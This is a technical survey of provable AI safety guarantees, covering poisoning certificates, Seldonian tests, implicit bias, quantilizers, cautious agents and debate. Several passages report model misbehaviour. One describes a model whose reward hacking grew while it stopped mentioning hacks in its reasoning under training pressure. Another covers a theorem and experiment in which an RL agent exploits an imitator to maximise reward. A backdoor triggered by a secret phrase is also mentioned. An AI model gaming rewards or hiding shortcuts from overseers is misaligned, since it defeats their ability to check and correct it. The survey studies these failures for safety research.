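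Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, bound how far altered data can move the weights of a single model. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, applies interval arithmetic to training itself:

1. Every weight starts with an interval of zero width, because the starting weights are known.
2. For each batch, the method bounds every example's gradient over all weights in the current intervals and all changes the attacker may make.
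3. For each weight, it assumes that the attacker alters the n examples that can do the most damage.
4. It moves both ends of the weight's interval by the resulting extreme updates.

At the end of training, the intervals contain every set of weights that the attacker could have produced. A verifier then checks whether the model gives the same answer to a given input with all of them.

In a training run with batches of 100 examples, a step size of 0.1, and each example's gradient clipped to between −1 and 1, replacing five examples in a batch changes the average gradient for one weight by at most 5 × 2/100 = 0.1. This shifts the weight by at most 0.01 in that step. Repeated over 100 steps, this direct effect could reach 1. The true bound is larger because uncertainty in the weight also makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain.

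Clipping again keeps the bound finite when attackers can insert whatever they like. Unlike DP-SGD's proof, this calculation has to go through the network's layers, and it covers only the run during which the developer performs it. It also uses the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack can achieve. To get useful bounds, Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

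The networks were therefore small, or only their last layers were trained on suspect data. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the final layers of a small retinal-scan classifier, with 3,000 scans of a new disease in each batch. With up to about 600 of those mislabeled, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. On handwritten digits, the method never beat Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models, but it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

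### Seldonian algorithms

Bounds on influence compare one training run with another. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms with a guarantee about behaviour itself. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is above zero when a model is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. (This δ has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy.) The algorithm a must satisfy

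> Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the random sample of data that it receives. The usual design has these steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate model, by any method.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or below. Otherwise return "no solution found".

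Suppose the candidate is unsafe, so its g is above zero. The algorithm returns it only if the upper bound on g is zero or below, in which case the bound is wrong. This happens with probability at most δ. The examples in the second part of the data are independent evidence because they played no role in choosing the candidate. The calculation uses only the candidate's scores on these examples, so the proof holds whether the candidate is a straight line or a large language model.

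Thomas and colleagues tested this approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a confidence of about 95%. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a standard learning algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with one to five months of data.

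"No solution found" counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that always returns it satisfies the guarantee. The probability also covers all runs, including those that return no model, so the guarantee can hold even when every released model is unsafe. For example, if a flawed training method produces only unsafe candidates and δ is 5%, the test may let through about 50 of them in 1,000 runs.

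A developer can also lose this protection by retraining after each rejection, because each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If that chance is up to 5% per attempt, the chance that at least one unsafe model passes in twenty independent attempts can reach 64%.

### Training from human feedback

Developers commonly fine-tune language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added a Seldonian test to this process. They used the human judgements to train one model to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. Finally, they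 tested the language model on prompts kept out of training. They proved that the probability of the method returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ.

The experiments covered three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. In 30 trials of the smallest with δ = 10%, no returned model was unsafe. However, every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can reject an unsafe one. Thirty trials without an unsafe model are also only just enough to suggest a failure rate below 10%, even assuming the trials are independent.

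A comparison with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test, is more informative. The researchers tried five limits on average cost, ranging from 0 down to −12, with only one trial per limit. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

The guarantee's meaning depends on the cost model. Average cost can hide rare disasters. For example, 999 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 900 have an average cost below zero. The position of zero is also somewhat arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model with a formula that depends only on the difference between two answers' costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well. They left out the extra terms in Safe RLHF that pushed the costs of harmful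 answers up and those of harmless answers down.

### How many trials a small failure rate takes

A more demanding safety measure is the probability that a model does something seriously harmful in a single use. If that probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). To show with 95% confidence that p is below p₀, this has to be at most 5% at p = p₀:

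> n ≥ ln(20)/p₀ ≈ 3/p₀

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. With the 4,000 prompts they kept for their safety test, Chittepu and colleagues could show at best a rate below about one in 1,300. Neither number depends on the size of the network.

Three million trials is a minimum, because a system that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If the true failure rate is one in two million, the system has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it must fail less than about once in 58 million uses. The standard calculation for a system that fails half as often as the limit therefore allows some failures and requires 7.7 million trials.

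When failures are rare, other statistical tests can be misleading or require a very large number of trials. Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t-test, which assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". If a model fails on average once in 4,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that 4,000 trials will include no failures. All the scores are then identical, so their measured spread is zero and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which assumes only that the scores are bounded. But for scores between 0 and 1, it would need about 1.5 trillion trials to reduce the margin of error to one in a million.

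### When the inputs change

A differential privacy guarantee holds however people use the model, because it applies to the weights themselves. It doesn't cover what users type in later or the data used in later ordinary fine-tuning. Each certificate against poisoning applies to a single input, so each new input needs its own check.

Seldonian guarantees are much more vulnerable to changes between training and use. Chittepu and colleagues state that theirs assumes prompts have the same distribution in both, and that it can weaken if language shifts or people rephrase requests to evade detection. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solution it returns but can't regulate one that another method has already trained.

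If no input becomes more than r times as likely as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of r. With r = 1,000, for example, a rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in a thousand. However, developers can rarely prove such a limit, and none exists when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose poisoned data have taught a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Three million ordinary test prompts will probably never include the phrase, but an attacker can put it in every prompt.

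## What has been proved about the solutions gradient descent picks?

Differential privacy and Seldonian tests work without anyone knowing what a network has learned, but proving that training produces a particular behaviour requires knowing which weights gradient descent ends up with. The training data rarely determine those weights. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples with infinitely many different sets of weights, and two networks that agree on every example may behave differently on other inputs.

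A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all fit perfectly. With a squared error, the gradient is always a multiple of the input, so gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only along the line through (1, 2). It stops at (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits. From (4, 0) it would stop at (4.2, 0.4). In both cases it reaches the solution nearest to its starting point.

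### The widest margin

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two categories by the sign of w · x. The data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Write y for an example's category, 1 or −1. The usual logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)), keeps falling as a correct w gets longer, so the weights grow forever and only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where it settles. For every separable dataset, every starting point and every small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

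> w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder that grows at most like ln ln t

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y ŵ · x ≥ 1 for every example. Its direction gives the boundary with the widest margin, meaning that the nearest training example is as far from the boundary as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, compares this to the shortest solution in the squared-error case.

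In one of Soudry and colleagues' test datasets, the examples nearest the boundary are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one category and their negatives in the other. The direction (1, 0) classifies these four correctly, but its boundary is only 0.5 away from two of them. Gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 1), whose boundary is 1.41 away from all four.

This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as y w · x grows. Once this number is 10 for the nearest examples and 20 for the others, each of the nearest contributes about 22,000 times as much as a more distant example with a vector of the same length. The nearest examples therefore determine the final direction of the weights.

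For a linear classifier, an example's distance to the boundary is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The theorem is therefore a guarantee that training produces robustness. Ordinary training converges to the linear classifier that maximizes the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer on any training example, even though the objective has no term for robustness.

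Convergence is very slow, however. The error in the direction typically shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it takes the square of the number of steps: a million instead of a thousand, then a trillion. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which their theorem doesn't cover:

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
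|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss, measured on images kept out of training, more than doubled while the share of mistakes fell. Growing weights make a classifier more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. A developer who stopped training when the validation loss began to rise would have missed the improvement in accuracy.

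The result also depends on the training method. In a two-dimensional test, Adam, an optimiser commonly used for language models, reached a boundary that did not have the widest margin. For AdaGrad, a related method, the final direction can depend on the starting point and step size.

### Deeper networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which multiplying all weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α:

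> f(x; αw) = α^L · f(x; w)

For example, doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without a final bias quadruples the output, so L = 2. The condition excludes many modern designs. A shortcut that adds a layer's input unchanged to its output violates the condition, because the shortcut does not scale with the weights.

Suppose gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the logistic loss has brought the training loss low enough that every example must be classified correctly. Lyu and Li's work, together with a later proof by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, then shows that the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of this problem:

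> minimise ‖w‖² subject to y · f(x; w) ≥ 1 for every training example

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be even a local minimum. For linear classifiers, the problem is to find the widest margin, and every KKT point is the solution. For deeper networks, the theorem narrows the possible outcomes but does not determine which one occurs.

Experiments are consistent with these results. According to the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li saw margins keep growing on handwritten digits and CIFAR images after the networks had fitted the training data. Since margins and robustness are closely related, they suggested that longer training might make networks more robust.

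### Very wide networks

Lyu and Li assume that training reaches a low loss. For very wide networks, other proofs establish that it does, using the same argument as the convergence theorem for certified training. Take a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units, fixed output weights of 1/√m or −1/√m, and n training inputs of length 1. Let r be the list of its errors on those inputs. Under gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors,

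> dr/dt = −H r

The neural tangent kernel is an n-by-n matrix H in which each entry is the dot product of the network's gradients on two examples. As in the earlier theorem, the errors shrink exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above a positive number λ/2.

In a wide network, H stays close to its starting value because the errors vanish before any unit's weights can move far. Adding up one unit's movement over the whole of training gives a limit of

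> 2√n · ‖r₀‖ / (λ√m)

where r₀ is the list of initial errors. For 100 examples with ‖r₀‖ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 2,000/√m. With 100 million hidden units it is 0.2, while a unit with 100 standard normal starting weights has a weight vector about 10 long.

This proof works only if the weights stay close to their starting values. Each hidden unit then responds to nearly the same inputs after training as before, and the network behaves almost like a linear model on random features. Such proofs help explain why training can fit the data, but practical networks usually learn new features, which these proofs don't cover.

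### Training can miss a robust network

Theorems that allow the features to change are less encouraging for safety. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) starts with an example that shows why a network can be fragile even if it has a wide margin in terms of its weights.

With 10,000 dimensions, their dataset has one example per dimension, equal to 100 in that dimension and zero elsewhere. Half belong to each category. Two networks can classify them, each with one hidden unit per example:

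- In network A, unit j computes ReLU(0.02xⱼ − 1). It outputs 1 on its own example, and on every other example its total is −1, well below the level at which it switches on.
- In network B, unit j computes ReLU(0.01xⱼ). It also outputs 1 on its own example, but on every other example its total is exactly zero, so the slightest push switches it on.

Both networks add the outputs of the units for the positive category and subtract the outputs of the other units, and both give 1 or −1 on every example. The squares of all weights and biases add up to 20,004 in A and 10,001 in B, so B does better on the minimisation problem, but it is much less robust. An attacker can take a positive example and add 0.04 in each of the 5,000 dimensions that belong to negative examples. Each of the 5,000 negative units then outputs 0.0004, so together they subtract 2 and B's output drops from 1 to −1. This perturbation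 has length 2.83, whereas no perturbation shorter than 50 can change A's answer on any of the examples.

A certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, whereas the minimisation problem measures the margin relative to the size of the weights. The two measures agree in a linear classifier, where the Lipschitz constant is the length of w, but they can differ in a network with hidden layers. Close to a positive example, a perturbation of length 1 changes A's output by at most 0.02 but can change B's by about 0.7.

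Vardi and colleagues' general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks. It assumes that all training inputs have length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, that both categories are reasonably common, and that the inputs are nearly perpendicular. The number of examples m must be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs. Under these conditions, some network withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d. But at every KKT point, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) can fool the network on every training example.

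The theorem therefore covers every width and every starting point from which training reaches a low enough loss. A single perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the category, changes the network's classification of every example. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it also works on every other network that gradient flow could produce from the same data. Attackers have also found such universal and transferable perturbations for real networks, so implicit bias is a plausible partial explanation for them.

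The theorem covers only small datasets, since for random inputs m can only be about √d. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues trained on as many as d^1.5 random examples. The same kind of perturbation still made the network misclassify every example near the margin. When the dataset was larger than the theorem allows, those examples made up at least 92% of the data. Increasing the network's width from 100 units to 8,000 made almost no difference.

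*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit on the number of examples and proves a result about new inputs. The data form k clusters, each belonging to a single category, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. If the training set has somewhat more than k examples and the loss becomes low enough, gradient flow converges to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But perturbations much shorter than √d change this network's answers, even though another two-layer network would withstand perturbations proportional to √d.

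Both conclusions hold for any width, so adding units neither causes harmful overfitting nor makes the network robust. A developer who tested such a network on fresh samples would find high accuracy and no sign of the weakness. The theorems concern ordinary training on idealised data, so they don't show that methods with different objectives, such as adversarial and certified training, have the same problem.

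### Changing the activation function

A small change to the architecture may be enough to reverse this outcome. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider K clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, grouped into two categories. They replace each unit's ReLU(w · x) with

> ReLU(w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For larger p, the output falls more steeply as the angle between the input and the unit's weights grows, which makes each unit more likely to specialise in a single cluster.

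Min and Vidal compare two classifiers that such networks can represent, one whose units respond to the average direction of each category and one whose units respond to individual cluster centres. Both are accurate when the clusters are tight, but perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K fool the first, while the second withstands perturbations of length up to almost 0.71 for p ≥ 2.

With K = 100 and 50 clusters in each category, the critical length for the first classifier is 0.1. Starting from a positive cluster centre, the attacker moves 0.01 away from each positive centre and 0.01 towards each negative one. The first classifier's positive total falls from 1 to 0.5 and its negative total rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output reaches zero. For p = 3, the second classifier cubes each contribution before adding. Its positive score is 0.99³ (about 0.97), while the 50 negative contributions total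 0.00005.

Min and Vidal proved these robustness results for classifiers they constructed by hand. They conjecture that gradient flow finds the first classifier when p = 1 and the second when p is 3 or somewhat more, and they support this with a partial analysis and experiments. The conjecture requires tight clusters, enough data, a wide network, long training and very small random starting weights. Frei and colleagues proved that ordinary training produces a fragile network, so that result is better established than the proposed remedy. In Min and Vidal's experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks, but these measurements don't guarantee robustness.

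### Transformers

Recent proofs cover the training of transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer's attention layer computes a weighted average over positions in its input. It scores each position, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Some of the new results resemble the widest-margin theorem. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a minimal attention model has to find the matching entry in a sequence and copy the associated value. The paper proves, under technical assumptions and a condition that the data meet with high probability, that gradient descent on the squared error drives the attention parameters towards a widest-margin solution. These parameters grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and attention ends up entirely on the true match. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards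 Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds a related bias when a model learns its attention scores together with the values it averages. Attention concentrates on a few positions even when a more even spread could represent the same function.

Other proofs track how a model acquires one particular skill:

- *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) includes a proof about detecting whether a string contains a certain symbol. Training first adjusts the output weights, then opens a gap between that symbol's attention score and the others. Finally it fixes the attention and fits the output weights again, which is a convex problem.
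- *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) considers inputs in which each position has a group of relevant positions. Its proof shows that gradient steps raise the attention scores within the groups and lower the others.
- *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) rewards only the final answer on a graph problem. Its proof reduces the training of the attention layer to three changing numbers.
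- *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies when step-by-step reasoning extends to problems longer than those in training.

Conclusions about the symbol-detection model can depend heavily on string length, because no fixed score gap keeps the attention on the right symbol at every length. If the symbol appears once in a string of length m and its score exceeds the others by Δ, the other symbols together receive a share (m − 1)/(exp(Δ) + m − 1) of the attention. With a gap of 10, that share is about 4% for 1,000 symbols but 98% for a million.

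These theorems prove that a model learns to do a task, but a safety guarantee would usually have to show that it has not also learned to do something else on inputs unlike the training data.

### Finding the effects of training by measurement

Developers of frontier models mostly learn which solution training has reached by examining the finished model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the model introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes how reward hacking changed in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose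 from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

A model can respond to pressure on its reasoning by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts also kept whatever reward they earned, so the objective itself may have favoured silence, even without implicit bias. When Google hid the reasoning from the grading process in a comparable run, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

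## What has been proved about idealised learners and agents?

Theorems about gradient descent follow real training closely, but they describe simple behaviour, such as which boundary a classifier learns. Some theorists instead assume that an agent reasons perfectly from its evidence, or always finds the best action for its objective, without considering how to build it. The agent's behaviour then follows from its beliefs and objective, so a proof can address harmful goals as well as small changes to an input. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that making an advanced agent cautious is a non-trivial problem even with unlimited computing power. The Scientist AI theorem, covered in the next section, concerns a system that only makes predictions.

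### Quantilizers

An agent that maximises a score picks whatever scores highest, even if the score leaves out something people care about. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a milder alternative called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether its trades cause a crash.

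A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random from that fraction.

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden harm of action a, which nobody needs to know. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution raises the probability of any remaining action by a factor of at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a, then

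> expected cost = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (trusted expected cost)/q

If actions drawn from the trusted distribution have an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose the most harmful action every time.

The proof fails if hidden effects can also be beneficial. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good, so their average cost is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor's original setting rules this out by allowing only hidden effects that are harmful or neutral.

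A quantilizer can be more dangerous when it makes repeated decisions. If a catastrophe takes ten particular actions in a row, and a person takes each with probability 0.1, the person would cause it once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that makes each decision separately with q = 0.1 could cause it every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions in environments with finitely many states, and gives an efficient algorithm.

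Developers can already do something similar with a language model by drawing 100 answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. No answer then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. But developers lack a trusted distribution to draw from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and asks where trusted distributions come from. Nobody can prove that a trained network's answers have an average hidden cost of 0.001, least of all for long plans in unfamiliar situations. Optimising less strongly also reduces performance, and for this reason *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that it would be a cost-effective safeguard.

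### Agents that respect precedent

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no trusted distribution, but it does need a mentor, who may be a person. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who worked on randomised smoothing.) The agent holds a list of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the hypotheses with the highest weights until they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%.
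2. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these hypotheses gives it.
3. It follows the plan with the highest such value, unless the mentor might do much better or every plan's value is zero. In those cases the mentor chooses the action.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory:

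> the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true hypothesis, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The designers don't have to describe E or know that it is bad.

The proof adds a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the added one keeps c times the weight of the true one. The true hypothesis is unlikely to lose much weight, because the chance that its weight ever falls below w/k is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore considers the added hypothesis and assigns a value of zero to any plan that would immediately cause E. It then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

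For w = 1% and c = 1/1,000, limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires β = 99.99995%. A designer wouldn't know w or c, so the theorem shows that a safe β exists but not how to find it. The agent also avoids new things that are harmless, and the theorem gives no protection against anything the mentor has already done once.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of its asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results are asymptotic and give no rate of convergence.

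### Imitators that ask for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same pessimism to an agent that only copies a demonstrator. The agent holds hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

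Suppose one leading hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action without asking, so it has zero probability of taking one the demonstrator would never take.

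A setting α controls how many hypotheses count as leading. The true one stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is again its initial weight. The researchers also bound the total amount of asking: if one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the results, the expected total is at most

> (number of actions) · (24/w + 12)/α³

With two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the true hypothesis stays in the set with a probability of at least 99%, but the limit on asking for help is about 5 × 10¹⁵, so high that an imitator could ask at every step of any realistic run without exceeding it. An imitator can ask far less often than the limit allows. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

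### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Both proofs assume that the true hypothesis is on the agent's initial list. If it isn't, Bayes' rule tends to concentrate the weight on the false hypotheses that best fit the data. These may all agree in a situation where they are all wrong, so the agent sees no disagreement and acts without asking for help.

A longer list makes the assumption easier to believe. Cohen and Hutter suggest using the set of all world-models that a computer program can approximate, which would make the assumption almost harmless. But w then becomes tiny, and nobody can compute the updated weights. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the assumption is unrealistic for their imitator in many contexts, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

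A trained deep network has no counterpart to the weighted list of hypotheses. Training produces one set of weights, and no known procedure recovers from them the other hypotheses that fit the data equally well, such as the one the precedent theorem relies on. A developer could train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, but networks with the same design and data may share the same mistake.

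### How a strong optimiser exploits an imitator's doubt

Developers of language models usually train a model to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward. To prevent strange behaviour, they limit how far reinforcement learning can move the model from the original imitator. They measure this distance with the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over what the new model does. If the new model always does something to which the imitator gave probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). A limit of 10 on the total divergence therefore lets the new model always do something that the imitator would do about one time in 22,000.

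This protects people only if harmful behaviour is very unlikely under the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a good imitator may not meet this condition. Suppose a person never takes some action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because the data don't rule it out. By the usual measure, the imitator is almost perfect. Yet an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the person.

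The paper's main theorem makes the problem much worse. It applies to an ideal Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses are all computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is another that agrees with it until some new event happens and then maximises the reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so if the second program is 200 bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore switch to near-maximal reward after the event with a total divergence from the imitator of at most 200 · ln 2, or about 139. Over a million tokens, this is about 0.0001 per token.

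The precedent theorem relies on the same kind of hypothesis, which departs from the familiar pattern only after a new event. This hypothesis leads a pessimistic agent to avoid the event, but it allows an optimiser that must stay close to the imitator to depart from the pattern once the event has happened. More training data helps little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

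Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral as the imitator. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a limit of 20 on how far it could depart from Mixtral's predictions over the whole conversation, and it used much of this at the start by saying nothing. Once silence was the pattern, Mixtral predicted more silence, so the agent could continue while using little of what remained. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's conversations in 89% of comparisons. The agent therefore steered an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Silence was probably also the best way to earn reward, but it would be simple even if it weren't, so the experiment doesn't test the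 theorem's idea that maximising reward takes only a short program.

As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring the distance from the imitator that asks for help. That imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's as long as the true hypothesis is in its set, so staying close to the imitator means staying at least as close to the demonstrator. How to approximate such an imitator with a large network is an open question. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using a group of networks where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

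### Debate

A mentor or demonstrator is little help with a task that nobody can do or check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such tasks in 2018. Two models argue about an answer, a person judges a small part of the argument, and training rewards the winner.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study questions that can be settled by a long series of steps, some of which need human judgement. Model A writes out every step, model B points to one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If human judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest side has to do only slightly more work than the computation requires, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the number of steps.

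Real judgements vary, so another version of the protocol treats each one as a probability. It assumes that if all these probabilities shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this figure. The number of judgements grows with K². For K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a version the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants.

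These theorems are about strategies, and they become relevant to training when it reaches an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. The side with the true answer must then win at least as often as it would by playing the honest strategy, because otherwise it would switch.

Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of computation, so in recursive debate, debater A splits a claim into smaller claims and debater B picks one to dispute. But a dishonest A can hide which smaller claim is false. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factors. B can quickly test that the number is not prime, but finding the false claim would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

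*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task so that B only has to estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true. A earns points by choosing a claim and correctly predicting whether B's estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither model knows which, B can give each a 90% chance of being true, and A has no reliable way to earn points.

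The guarantee requires arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to small errors in their parts. An argument has stability ρ if, when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000. The theorem also assumes that A can answer every smaller claim. A must commit to a strategy first, and B then chooses the best response. At any such equilibrium, A answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided the assumptions hold for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels of splitting. Without stability, an honest B can still defeat false arguments, but the protocol may reject true ones. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition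 of stability.

The conditions are strict. With ρ = 4, ten levels and ε = 1%, A's accuracy is guaranteed to be above 95% if the assumptions fail on no more than about two questions in a billion and the models come within about two billionths of a point of their best possible scores. The last round alone is worth up to one point. Training would need on the order of a million debates to get a useful signal.

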